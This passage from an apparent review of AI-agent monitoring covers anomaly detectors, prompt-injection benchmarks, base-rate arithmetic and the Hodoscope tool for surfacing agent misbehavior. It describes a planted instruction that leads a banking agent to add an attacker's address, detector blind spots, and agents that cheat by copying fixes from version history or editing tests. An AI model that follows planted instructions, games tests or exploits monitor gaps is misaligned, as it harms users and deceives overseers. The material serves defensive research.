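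The two studies are compatible because new tasks are a problem when they bring unfamiliar tools and inputs, as in RAS-Eval, and much less of a problem when the agent keeps using the same tools. An operator could check coverage before assigning an agent a new kind of work, since this requires only an unlabeled list of tool calls.

### Moving to another benchmark

Switching from AgentDrift to AgentDojo changes the tools, the tasks, the attacks, the source of the traces and the definition of a successful hijacking. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools appear in AgentDrift, and about 70% of the AgentDojo traces contain none of those 7. The table compares three tests of each representation, and its first column of results gives ranges across the five domains.

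| Representation | AUROC in a new AgentDrift domain | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten summary features | 0.79–0.90 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Tool counts with summary features | 0.74–0.86 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Call sequence with summary features | 0.64–0.74 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step embeddings | 0.90–0.96 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Full text | 0.98–1.00 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

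None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than guessing on AgentDojo. At its original threshold, the detector that used tool counts flagged 22.4% of harmless runs and 22.5% of hijacked runs. The last column shows that detectors trained on other AgentDojo tasks can detect hijackings there. An untrained language-model judge also did well on the same runs, which suggests that the problem is learning from a single benchmark.

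Unfamiliar tools cannot fully explain why the two detectors that read text failed on AgentDojo, because both performed well on AgentDrift domains where every tool was new. A likelier reason is that the same program generated all five AgentDrift domains, so the template wording that reveals each trace's category carries over to a new domain but not to a new benchmark. The step-embedding detector is Abbasi and colleagues' own version of the design in *DriftNet* (2026), whose code was not public, so its scores are not DriftNet's.

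Removing all digits hardly changed the full-text detector's AUROC, even though "2026" is common in ordinary traces and rare in hijacked ones. Anonymizing names also hardly changed it. The differences between ordinary and hijacked traces are spread across so many words that removing or replacing a few has little effect.

In the AgentDojo benchmark, five fixed phrases from the planted instructions appear in 99.6% of hijacked runs, 94.7% of runs where the attack failed, and no harmless runs. A rule that searches for these phrases separates hijacked from harmless runs with an AUROC of 0.998. The rule detects planted instructions whether or not the agent obeyed them, so a detector that scores 0.996 on AgentDojo may have learned nothing about how a hijacked agent behaves.

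The transfer test covers only one pair of benchmarks in one direction, with few harmless AgentDojo runs, and one model, GPT-4o, produced 81% of the hijacked runs. Even with the hijacked runs reweighted to match the mix of models in the harmless runs, the detector with tool counts still scored only 0.486. Because the two benchmarks differ in so many ways, Abbasi and colleagues cannot say which difference caused the failure.

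### The same problem in prompt classifiers

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran a broader test on classifiers that sort individual prompts into malicious and harmless. Fomin trained probes on the activations of four language models, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total. Fomin trained the probes on 17 of the datasets, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for every dataset. The usual evaluation instead mixes all the datasets and tests on prompts held back from the mixture.

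With Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 in the usual evaluation to 0.912. Across the four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. These figures are averages, and individual results varied widely. On one dataset of hijacked tool calls, a probe on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks, while a probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none.

A classifier trained to identify which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from was right 96.6% of the time, against 5.6% for guessing. Many of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognizing the dataset was enough to label the prompt correctly. For example, the harmless prompts in one dataset were emails from the energy company Enron, so a probe could learn that anything formatted like an Enron email is safe.

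Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight and removing the directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. The best remedy raised accuracy by 0.7 points. Removing the identifying directions lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect, so information about a prompt's source partly overlaps with information about its danger. Deleting individual features that depended on particular datasets had little effect, so Fomin does not claim that these features cause the drop. Wang, Wei and colleagues go further in *False Sense of Security* and report controlled experiments confirming that such probes learn superficial patterns instead of harmfulness.

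In one comparison, Fomin removed a whole category of prompts from training instead of a single dataset, which is closer to testing on a new kind of harm. The table shows the accuracy on each category.

| Category | One dataset left out | Whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks, which try to talk a model out of its safety rules | 70.8% | 69.8% |
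| Instructions planted in outside material | 62.3% | 61.6% |

For two categories, examples from other datasets of the same kind had barely helped, so removing them made almost no difference. For plainly harmful requests, the probe lost more than a quarter of its accuracy and missed most of the prompts. How well a detector handles an unseen category seems to depend on the category, which the operator cannot know in advance. These probes also classify only a model's input, but an agent's actions may become harmful without a malicious prompt.

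### Why thresholds fail when the ranking survives

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but a session triggers an alert only if its score is above a set threshold. Suppose three harmless sessions score 1, 2 and 3, three harmful ones score 4, 5 and 6, and the threshold is 3.5. The detector makes no errors. If a new agent version adds 3 points to every score, the harmless sessions score 4, 5 and 6 and the harmful ones 7, 8 and 9. The AUROC is still 1.0, but the detector now flags every session. If the new version subtracted 3 points instead, the detector would flag none of them.

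The step-embedding detector showed both errors, although its AUROC stayed above 0.90 in every held-out AgentDrift domain. On the standard test, its false-positive rate was 0.1% and its recall about 80%. In the medical, coding and web domains, harmless traces scored 5 to 7 logits higher than in training, and the false-positive rate rose to between 5% and 11%. Recall fell to 62% in email and 35% in banking. The detector embeds the name of a new tool as text, so it has no untrained input, and fixing the input for unknown tools, as dropout does, would not have prevented these errors.

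The threshold that best balanced precision and recall for Fomin's probes also varied by dataset. It was 0.01 for two of the datasets and 0.73 for another. An operator who set the threshold at 0.01 would get far too many alerts on data that needed 0.73, and far too few if the values were reversed.

### A monitor built from healthy runs alone

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, provides more direct evidence about detectors that learn without examples of harm. The main monitor learns from healthy runs to predict the features of an agent's next step, including its output, the model's uncertainty and the action it takes. The prediction error measures how surprising the step is, and a running total accumulates the surprise:

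Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ is the surprise at step t, standardized against healthy runs, and k is a small allowance that lets the total fall when nothing unusual is happening. The monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold, which is also set using only healthy runs.

Accumulating evidence helps detect failures that develop slowly, but it also magnifies harmless changes. Suppose the allowance is 0.5 and the threshold is 5. If a new model makes every step one standard deviation more surprising, the total grows by about 0.5 per step and reaches the threshold after ten steps, even though nothing has gone wrong.

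Dubey built the monitor on healthy runs of an agent using Qwen 2.5 7B, then applied it to an agent using Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks, tools and types of deliberately introduced failure. Changing the language model was enough to make the monitor little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.527 and false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After Dubey refitted the monitor to healthy runs of the Llama agent, the AUROC rose to 0.885, which shows that the new agent's failures were detectable.

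Most of these failures were ordinary faults, such as loops, tool errors and drifting off task, so the experiment does not measure how well the monitor would catch a theft. But it shows that the detector's baseline for normal behavior can be specific to one model, even when the detector was not trained on attacks.

On a public collection of agent failures from another project, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.745. But at a threshold meant to allow false alarms on 5% of healthy runs, it caught only 4.8% of the failures, about as many as random alerts would. Besides the change of dataset, part of the reason is that in 61% of the failed runs, the trace ended within three steps of the first error, which left little time for the total to build up. The monitor caught 51% of the failures in which at least nine steps followed the error.

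### What recalibration can and cannot restore

The easiest fix is to reset the threshold using recent local sessions, which don't need to be labeled. The operator scores a sample of them and chooses the threshold that flags an acceptable share. If reviewers can handle alerts on 2% of sessions, the operator sets the threshold just below the fourth-highest score in a sample of 200.

This controls the number of alerts but doesn't change how the detector ranks the sessions. If the ranking is no better than chance, as it was for the detectors moved from AgentDrift to AgentDojo, a threshold that flags 2% of all sessions will catch only about 2% of the harmful ones. The operator would see a manageable number of alerts and no sign that the detector had stopped working.

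Abbasi and colleagues tried a version of this repair in the held-out domains, using 200 unlabeled traces to set a threshold that reproduced the alert rate from the standard test. The average false-positive rate of the detector with tool counts fell from 50–72% to 22–31%. A later analysis of the sequence detector, which assumed that 2% of sessions were hijacked, found that it caught only 12–27% of the hijacked sessions.

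The right alert rate also depends on the share of sessions that are harmful, which cannot be determined from unlabeled data. Suppose half the sessions in a test set are harmful and a perfect detector flags only those, for an alert rate of 50%. If an operator uses the same rate for an agent with 2% harmful sessions, the detector will flag at least 48 of every 98 harmless ones. Basing the rate on the number of alerts reviewers can check is safer, but recall is then unknown.

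Refitting the whole detector, as Dubey did for the Llama agent, can also restore the ranking. Refitting needs local runs that someone has confirmed to be healthy, and Dubey found that these runs must closely match the conditions of use, including the tools and the model's settings. In a small test with a setting that makes the model's choices more random, a monitor still raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs, even though it had been fitted to healthy runs at the same setting.

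Refitting the detector on unchecked sessions is risky because a new agent version may introduce harmless changes in behavior and a new kind of harm at the same time. Refitting on the version's first week of work will probably stop the false alarms, but the detector may also start to treat the harm as normal. To avoid this, someone has to review those sessions when the old detector is least reliable.

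## Whether an unusual action is a dangerous one

Refitting a detector can stop false alarms about harmless updates, but its score still measures only how unusual a session is. Someone has to decide what to do about the sessions it flags, based on how often unusual sessions are harmful and how common harm is overall.

### Four combinations

An agent's behavior can be usual or unusual to the detector, and harmless or harmful in its effects.

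| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | A coding agent opens a file, fixes a bug and runs the tests. The detector correctly stays silent. | A coding agent reads the project's history, as programmers often do, and copies the official fix. This is a miss. |
| Unusual | An office agent changes a password for the first time, because the IT department asked. This is a false alarm. | An office agent mails the company's passwords to an outsider. This is a true alert. |

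The benchmark that Abbasi and colleagues used includes harmful actions that look ordinary and harmless ones that look like attacks. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) describes a banking agent whose user wants to apply for a loan and check the fees. The fee lookup returns a planted "policy" telling the agent to send sensitive information to an outside address for verification, and the agent adds that address as a beneficiary. Banks add beneficiaries all the time, so tool names alone give a detector little basis for flagging the call. The attack is detectable from the address, because all of the user's listed contacts have addresses at the bank.

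In one of the hard negatives, an email thread asks for a document to be forwarded to an audit address, and the agent's summary of the thread mentions a $5,000 payment to a vendor. Both details look like signs of an attack, but the audit address belongs to the user's own company, and the agent does only what the user asked.

A session also looks more ordinary when less of it is harmful. As a check on their benchmark, Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained a simple classifier on surface features of labeled traces. It detected 88.0% of the hijackings in which the agent served the attacker until the end, but only 23.1% of those with a single hijacked step among ordinary ones and 8.2% of those in which the agent followed the attacker briefly and then recovered.

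### How much an alert raises the odds of harm

Let H mean that a session is harmful and A that the detector raises an alert. Bayes' rule gives the chance of each explanation for an alert:

P(H | A) = P(A | H) P(H) / P(A)

P(not H | A) = P(A | not H) P(not H) / P(A)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(A):

P(H | A) / P(not H | A) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(A | H) / P(A | not H)]

The left side is the odds of harm after an alert. The first factor on the right is the odds before the alert, which come from the base rate. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false-positive rate.

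Novelty therefore indicates danger only to the extent that the detector flags harmful sessions more often than harmless ones. If it flags 20% of both, the ratio of the two rates is 1 and an alert provides no information. Alerts from the detector with tool counts were uninformative in this way after Abbasi and colleagues moved it to AgentDojo. The ratio can also fall below 1. If a software update makes ordinary sessions look unusual while thieves keep using routine commands, flagged sessions are less likely to be harmful than the rest.

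Recall for unprecedented harm is unknown, so the likelihood ratio is also unknown. Any figure from a test on known attacks is a proxy for it.

### When harmful sessions are rare

In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share. They recalculated their own results for lower base rates. The detector that combines tool counts with summary features had a recall of 0.771 and a false-positive rate of 0.192, for a likelihood ratio of about 4. If 2% of sessions are hijacked, the odds are

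(0.02 / 0.98) × (0.771 / 0.192) ≈ 0.082

and the precision is 0.082 / 1.082, or 0.076. Among 1,000 sessions, 20 are hijacked and the detector flags about 15 of them. It also flags about 188 of the 980 harmless sessions, so reviewers get roughly 12 false alerts for every true one. If half the sessions were hijacked, as in many test sets, the same detector would have a precision of 80%.

The sequence detector had a higher precision, 0.238 at the same base rate, but it missed almost a third of the hijacked sessions. When the base rate falls to one in 1,000, the first detector's precision drops to 0.004, or one true alert in 250.

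Precision also depends on the mix of harmless sessions. The detector with tool counts flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless traces but 38.7% of hard negatives. With 2% of sessions hijacked, its precision would be 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if they were all hard negatives. The 0.076 figure is for a mix in which 27% of harmless sessions are hard negatives. An accounting agent that pays invoices all day could produce a larger share of hard negatives than a coding agent, so an operator can't rely on another organization's precision figure even when the base rates match.

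The training data for these detectors included hard negatives, which are harmless actions that resemble attacks, labeled as harmless. A novelty detector learns without such labels, so it may have less trouble than these detectors with hard negatives that are routine at the company and more trouble with those that are new.

Rearranging Bayes' rule gives the false-positive rate f that an operator needs for a target precision p, with recall r and base rate b:

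f = r × [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − p) / p]

Suppose one session in 10,000 is harmful, the detector catches 80% of harmful sessions, and the operator wants at least half of the alerts to be true. Then the false-alarm rate can be at most about 0.00008, or one false alarm in 12,500 harmless sessions. Catching every harmful session would raise this limit only to 0.0001. Such a low rate is also hard to verify. The operator would have to see about 37,500 independent harmless sessions without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.00008.

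The rate of one harmful session in 10,000 is an assumption, because the true rate for working agents is unknown. SecurityBrief, a technology news outlet, reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding agents' sessions over five months. The monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them prompted by deliberate tests, and no real session reached the highest level. That is fewer than one moderate alert per 10,000 sessions. This figure is at best a rough guide to the rate of harmful sessions, because an alert is not a confirmed case of harm and the count excludes any harm the monitor missed.

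### Axelsson's argument about base rates

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before there were AI agents. Axelsson described a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records (*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, 2000). Only 2 in every 100,000 records would then come from an intrusion. Even a detector that caught all of these would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alerts to be genuine. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alerts would be genuine.

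Axelsson thought low precision would do damage even if staff had time to investigate every alert, because they would learn to ignore the alerts. No one had run experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations, steel mills and large ships suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its alerts were false.

Axelsson then compared the requirement with published test results. The anomaly detectors' false-positive rates were at least ten times too high. The best signature detectors came close to the target, but signature detectors' detection rates fell sharply when researchers tested them on previously unknown attacks.

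Axelsson acknowledged that the evidence was limited. Only one of the studies covered anomaly detection, and it tested simple statistical methods. The scenario also fits some intrusions poorly, since someone using a stolen account may leave traces in far more than ten records. Axelsson concluded that proving that detectors could not meet the standard would take as much work as proving that they could.

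The same arithmetic applies to agents. Recall and false-positive rates from tests of agent detectors also allow a comparison like Axelsson's. The last two columns below are calculations from those rates.

| Detector and test | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision if 2% of sessions are harmful | Precision if 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool counts with summary features, AgentDrift | 77% | 19% | 8% | 0.04% |
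| Call sequence with summary features, AgentDrift | 68% | 4.5% | 24% | 0.15% |
| Trajectory Guard, inserted errors | 91% | 5% | 27% | 0.2% |
| TraceAegis, clinic agent | 96% | 3% | 40% | 0.3% |
| Skynet, ATBench | 83% | 0.9% | 65% | 0.9% |

At a 2% base rate, the detectors that learn mainly from normal runs look usable. At a base rate of one in 10,000, even Skynet would raise more than 100 false alerts for each true one, and its false-positive rate is about 100 times the required 0.00008. The table probably overstates Skynet's performance, because its harmless and harmful traces came from different datasets. It probably also overstates the performance of all five detectors, because the tests used known kinds of harm.

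Axelsson's assumption that harm is very rare does not always hold. Agents often cheat on impossible tasks. In one collection that Zhong and colleagues studied, cheating made up 1.1% of all actions on such tasks. At that base rate, a detector with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 47%. Base rates are therefore less of an obstacle to detecting behavior that an agent repeats than to detecting a single catastrophic act.

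The base rate also depends on whether a monitor scores individual tool calls or whole sessions. Suppose one session in 10,000 is harmful, sessions average 100 tool calls, and a harmful session contains two harmful calls. Then only two calls in a million are harmful, a tenth of the share of intrusive records in Axelsson's example. A monitor that scores every call so that it can stop a harmful one before it runs works with this lower base rate. Scoring whole sessions avoids the lower rate but detects harm only after it has happened.

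### Abnormal and malicious

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why few organizations used machine learning to find network attacks despite years of research. They argued that machine learning is better at recognizing things similar to its training examples than at finding outliers. Ordinary network traffic also varies so much that harmless oddities appear constantly, and mistakes are far more serious than a bad product recommendation. A detector flags abnormal traffic, but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack, a problem Sommer and Paxson called the "semantic gap." Closing this gap often requires knowledge of local policy, because sites differ in what they allow.

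The semantic gap exists for agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) deals with AI agents that employees run on company computers without permission. It describes an agent and an ordinary script that run the same commands with the same pattern of network connections and differ only in the remote service they contact. A rule based on behavior alone must flag both or neither. The paper argues that these agents do what their users ask, with the users' own rights, so the relevant question is whether the company has authorized the tool. A hijacked agent no longer does what its user asks, but it still acts with the user's rights and through permitted tools.

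However, a monitor for agents can have information that a network monitor lacks. Network traffic rarely shows why a computer sent a message, but an agent's trace often comes with the user's request. Pinjari and Saint-Germain also give each session a list of the user's contacts. With that list, a monitor can flag any call whose inputs contain an email address that is not a contact's and does not share a domain with any contact's address. This check would flag the outside address in the loan case and pass the audit address in the hard negative.

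But this check works because someone already suspected that agents might send things to outsiders. It would miss an agent that deletes backups, and it would flag the first email to every new customer. The extra context narrows the semantic gap mostly for harms the designer has thought of.

The argument about variety applies more to coding agents than to agents that follow a set procedure. How much harm a false alert does depends on who receives it. According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, a security analyst loses a few minutes to a false alert, but if alerts go directly to users, a detector that interrupts every software build will lose their trust within a day.

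Sommer and Paxson mainly advised limiting a detector to a specific threat in a specific setting and finding out what the detector responds to. An operator can limit the setting by building a separate reference set for each type of agent. Limiting the detector to a specific threat conflicts with the purpose of novelty detection, since nobody can specify a threat that has no precedent.

### Novelty as a filter for review

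Low precision is less of a problem if a team uses alerts only to choose which sessions to read. With 2% of sessions hijacked, a reviewer who picks sessions at random reads 50 on average for each hijacking found, while one who reads only the sessions flagged by the detector with tool counts reads about 13. If the team has time to read 203 of 1,000 sessions, random selection finds 4 of the 20 hijacked ones and the detector finds 15. If only one session in 10,000 is hijacked, the detector still cuts the reading by a factor of four, but the reviewer has to read about 2,500 sessions for each hijacking found.

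Zhong and colleagues defend this use of novelty but warn that an unusual pattern may only reflect a model's preference for another way of debugging. They evaluate their tool by how many actions someone has to read before finding the first confirmed problem, and do not report precision or recall. The kind of novelty matters, because picking the most scattered actions did worse than random sampling on two of their three datasets.

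*OpenClawBench* (2026), a collection of agent traces, applies a similar principle to labeling. It uses fixed rules to give each trace a risk score, which determines which traces need closer examination but not how they are labeled, so the rules don't become the definition of an anomaly. The sampling plan covers both low and high scores, and both successful and failed tasks. Operators have a similar reason to read some unflagged sessions, since reviewers who see only alerts can't learn what the detector misses.

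Reviewers can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for network alarms, as a middle course between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. Bayes' rule shows how waiting could help. Suppose 2% of a company's agents are persistently compromised and each alert has a likelihood ratio of 4. The chance that an agent is compromised rises to about 8% after one alert, 25% after two and 57% after three.

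This calculation assumes that the alerts are independent. If an agent triggers three alerts because it has a new mail program, the second and third add almost no new evidence. Waiting for more alerts also gives a compromised agent time to act, which is tolerable if it is wasting computing time but much less so if it is deleting records.

### Weighting alerts by possible damage

That difference is the basis for weighting alerts by what the agent could destroy or expose. If a review costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth doing when

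P(harm | alert) × L > C

or when the chance of harm exceeds C / L. Suppose that a review costs $10. If an agent is about to delete a customer database worth $1 million, the review pays for itself whenever the chance of harm is above 1 in 100,000. If the agent is about to restart a test server, at a possible loss of $20, the chance has to be above 50%. A precision of 0.04% would be hopeless for the server and perfectly acceptable for the database. The calculation works only if the review comes before the deletion, because reviewing an irreversible loss afterwards cannot prevent it.

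Several recent works propose ways to rate the possible damage. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades agents' actions by three properties:

- whether the environment offers a way to restore the previous state
- whether the effect reaches beyond the user's own files and accounts
- whether the action gives someone lasting access or new powers

Its highest level covers sessions with two or more consequential actions of increasing severity, such as stealing data and then deleting it.

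*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which is about insuring companies against losses caused by agents, assigns numbers to irreversibility. These are some of its default weights:

| Action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Read, search or dry run | 0.00 |
| Write to a file under version control | 0.10 |
| Write to a file without version control | 0.60 |
| Delete with a way to restore | 0.70 |
| Send an email or other outside message | 0.80 |
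| Complete a financial transaction | 0.90 |
| Delete permanently | 1.00 |

If an operator multiplied these weights by the estimated chance of harm, an email with a 5% chance (0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04) would rank above an edit to a version-controlled file with a 20% chance (0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02). The default weights are meant to be adjusted, since a company with good backups can undo more. The paper adds further weights for each field of work. For coding, it emphasizes how far damage can spread, because one edit can affect other systems.

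A risk score can account for an agent's permissions before the agent acts. *Recursive Governance* (2026) rates an agent by the worst harm a bad output could cause, how far it operates without human supervision, and the severity of the tools available to it, whether or not it calls them. This score is the same for every session, so an operator could use it to choose a stricter threshold for a powerful agent but not to rank that agent's sessions.

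*SoK* (2025), a review of trust and authorization in agents, describes a rule that allows an action only if its risk is no higher than the system's current level of trust. By design, the risk depends on the action's possible impact and not on how likely the harm is. An operator could connect this rule to a novelty detector by lowering the trust level when a session becomes unusual. The agent could then keep reading files and editing drafts but would need approval to send money. A false alarm would delay a few actions without stopping the whole task.

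Weighting also affects how researchers compare defenses. *Ajar* (2026) measures which unnecessary tool calls a defense still lets an agent make, and gives more weight to calls that are hard to undo or have wide effects. If every call counted equally, a defense could score well by blocking unneeded calendar lookups while allowing unneeded money transfers. Recall has the same weakness when an agent stuck in a loop counts as much as a stolen database.

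### Does weighting help?

A damage rating can be wrong if its list of effects is incomplete. The table of weights assigns zero to reading and searching, so multiplying by the weight would give these calls no priority, however strange they were. But an agent can leak a password by including it in a web search. An operator who foresaw this would treat the search as an outside message. If nobody has foreseen a kind of harm, the rating and the detector can both miss it.

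Weighting the queue toward high-stakes actions could also lower precision. Pinjari and Saint-Germain's hard negatives include paying a genuine invoice and changing a password on request, which both involve money or access. A weighted queue would probably contain more cases like these. For the detector with tool counts, that would lower precision at a 2% base rate from 11.7% toward 3.9%. Weighting may still be worthwhile, because the true alerts would prevent larger losses.

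*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) handles legitimate high-stakes work by using two separate scales. One, from 1 to 10, measures how far the agent exceeded its authorization. The other measures the consequences of only the unauthorized actions, up to catastrophic and irreversible destruction. An agent that permanently deletes a database on request scores 1 on both scales, as does one that fixes a bug. Departure from instructions is more closely related to harm than departure from past behavior, but a person or another model must interpret the instructions to judge it.

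There is little direct evidence that weighting helps reviewers find unprecedented harm. The available results are about whether the ratings are consistent. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), which describes a format for recording the authority an organization has given an agent, compares two scoring formulas. The formulas ranked agents similarly (a correlation of 0.73), but when they sorted agents into five risk levels, they agreed only 46% of the time. A rule that blocks every action labeled "high" would therefore depend heavily on the choice of formula, more so than a queue that puts the riskiest cases first. The paper recommends using the score to set priorities and notice changes, and advises against using it to certify an agent as safe.

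Research on road traffic suggests a way to test whether unusual behavior is dangerous. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (2026), whose "agents" are road users, scores how far traffic scenes depart from learned normal behavior and checks whether higher scores go with physical signs of hazard, such as a short time to collision or a small gap between vehicles. The paper also uses these correlations to choose among versions of the score, so a strong correlation partly reflects that choice. A similar test for AI agents would use a sample of sessions that played no part in building the detector. People would rate the damage in each session without seeing its novelty score, and the evaluators would then compare the ratings with the scores.

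## Comparing groups of agents to find unknown misbehavior

Hodoscope, a tool built by Zhong and colleagues, finds actions that are much more common in one group of agents or tasks than in others. The groups can be several models on one benchmark, or one model on several kinds of task. The tool shows these actions to a person, who decides whether anything is wrong. Unlike a novelty detector, which scores an action by how far it lies from accepted behavior, Hodoscope doesn't require anyone to confirm beforehand that any group behaved well.

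Comparing groups works only if some groups misbehave more than others. A model that has had a lot of trial-and-error training may cheat in ways that a weaker model never learned, and a loophole in one benchmark will produce odd actions only on that benchmark. Harmless habits also differ between groups, so a person still has to read the actions to decide which are misbehavior. *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* (2026), the post that announced the tool, reports that language-model judges often accepted an agent's excuses for cheating, which is another reason to leave the decision to a person.

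### From tool calls to a ranked list

Hodoscope treats each tool call as a separate action. A language model first writes one short line on what the agent did and another on why it probably did so. The model has to leave out the names of files and projects. If an agent prints lines 360 to 380 of a file, the summary is "Read a range of lines from a source file", followed by a probable reason. Without this step, actions would cluster by project instead of by purpose.

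A second model converts each summary into an embedding of 3,072 numbers. A standard method called t-SNE then places the embeddings on a two-dimensional map, keeping similar summaries close together. Hodoscope temporarily duplicates actions from smaller groups so that large groups don't have too much influence on the layout.

Next, the tool estimates how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map, by placing a small bell curve over every action and averaging the curves. For a group g among K groups, the density difference at a point p is

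Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [1 / (K − 1)] Σ_{g′≠g} f_g′(p)

where f_g is the estimated density of group g. The second term is the average density of the other groups. The table gives invented densities for three coding agents.

| Kind of action | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Difference for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a source file | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Browse the project's history | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
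| Install an obscure program | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Delete a failing test | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The map would show a red patch where agent A browses the history. The obscure program is the rarest action in the table, but it would barely show. The deleted tests wouldn't show at all, because all three agents delete tests equally often.

A reviewer can explore the map and click on points to read the original calls, or work through a ranked list. The list starts with the action that has the largest density difference. After that, each remaining action i gets the score

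score(i) = w(Δ_g(xᵢ)) × min_{j∈S} ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

where xᵢ is its position on the map, S is the set of actions already on the list, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with the density difference. The distance term keeps the list from filling up with near-copies. If a history command has a weight of 1 and lies 0.2 units from the nearest listed action, an action with a weight of 0.1 has to be more than 2 units away to come before it.

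Zhong and colleagues paid about $35 to process 11,855 actions, mostly for the summaries. At that rate, a million actions would cost about $3,000.

The summaries leave out file names, so opening a file of passwords may look like opening any other file. The tool also maps each action separately, so if an agent steals data through an ordinary file read and an ordinary email, both actions could appear in crowded parts of the map.

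### The version-history flaw in Commit0

By comparing the traces of 15 models, Zhong and colleagues found the flaw in Commit0 that let agents copy the removed code from a project's history. A cluster of version-history commands was distinctive to MiniMax-M2.5, and the researchers discovered the copying when they read some of those commands.

OpenHands, which makes software for coding agents, had run the evaluations. According to its account, *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026), OpenHands fixed the problem by giving agents a copy of each project without its earlier history. It then ran the benchmark again.

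| Model | Score before | Score after | Runtime before | Runtime after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

The result for MiniMax-M2.5 is convincing because its score fell sharply and its runtime nearly quadrupled once the shortcut was gone. The evidence for the other four models is weaker. Every score is a multiple of one sixteenth, which is consistent with a benchmark of 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from solving eight tasks to solving three, while each of the others solved two fewer, a drop that could partly be luck. DeepSeek's model also got faster after the fix, though one would expect losing a shortcut to slow an agent down.

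A simpler check might also have found the flaw. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) advises evaluators to read successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found an unintended shortcut. MiniMax-M2.5 had the second-highest score of these five models and by far the shortest runtime.

### Two known exploits found again

The other tests used cheating that people had already documented. ImpossibleBench consists of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. Zhong and colleagues compared about 26,000 of GPT-5's actions on these tasks with about 7,000 on the ordinary versions. The map showed several separate clusters on the impossible tasks, including code that handled the tests as special cases and edits to the tests themselves.

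This comparison was favorable to Hodoscope because the benchmark's design nearly guarantees that cheating will be concentrated in one of the two groups, and two of Hodoscope's three authors had helped create the benchmark. An operator looking for unknown harm wouldn't know which two groups to compare.

The third test involved a model called iQuest-Coder-V1. Its developers had evaluated it on SWE-bench with outdated copies of the projects, which still contained the official fixes in their history. Zhong and colleagues compared its traces with those of four other models and found the exploit again, this time without looking for it specifically. Only 79 of the model's 4,006 actions used the "git log" command, but they formed a visible cluster.

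In each of the three cases, the researchers needed less than ten minutes of review and opened at most 12 actions on the map. They had built the tool themselves, so other reviewers might take longer.

### How soon a reviewer reaches the first case

Zhong and colleagues ran each test ten times, each with a random half of the actions and a new map. They also removed parts of the method in turn and tried other ways of ordering the actions. The table shows the average position of the first cheating action on the list.

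| How the actions were ordered | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope with older, weaker models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Density within the group, no comparison | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Distance from actions already listed | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Outlier clustering | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The random results are close to what a simple formula predicts. If m of N actions are cheating, a reviewer who reads in random order reaches the first one, on average, at position

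(N + 1) / (m + 1)

On ImpossibleBench, 297 of 26,375 actions were cheating, or about one in 89. Hodoscope reduced the amount of reading needed to find misbehavior by a factor of about 6 on Commit0, 23 on ImpossibleBench and 10 on SWE-bench.

Removing the summaries hurt performance most on SWE-bench, where the method became no better than random order. Replacing the models that write and embed the summaries with cheaper ones from 2024 made little difference. The cheaper models predate Commit0, so the method does not seem to depend on a model trained on information about an exploit.

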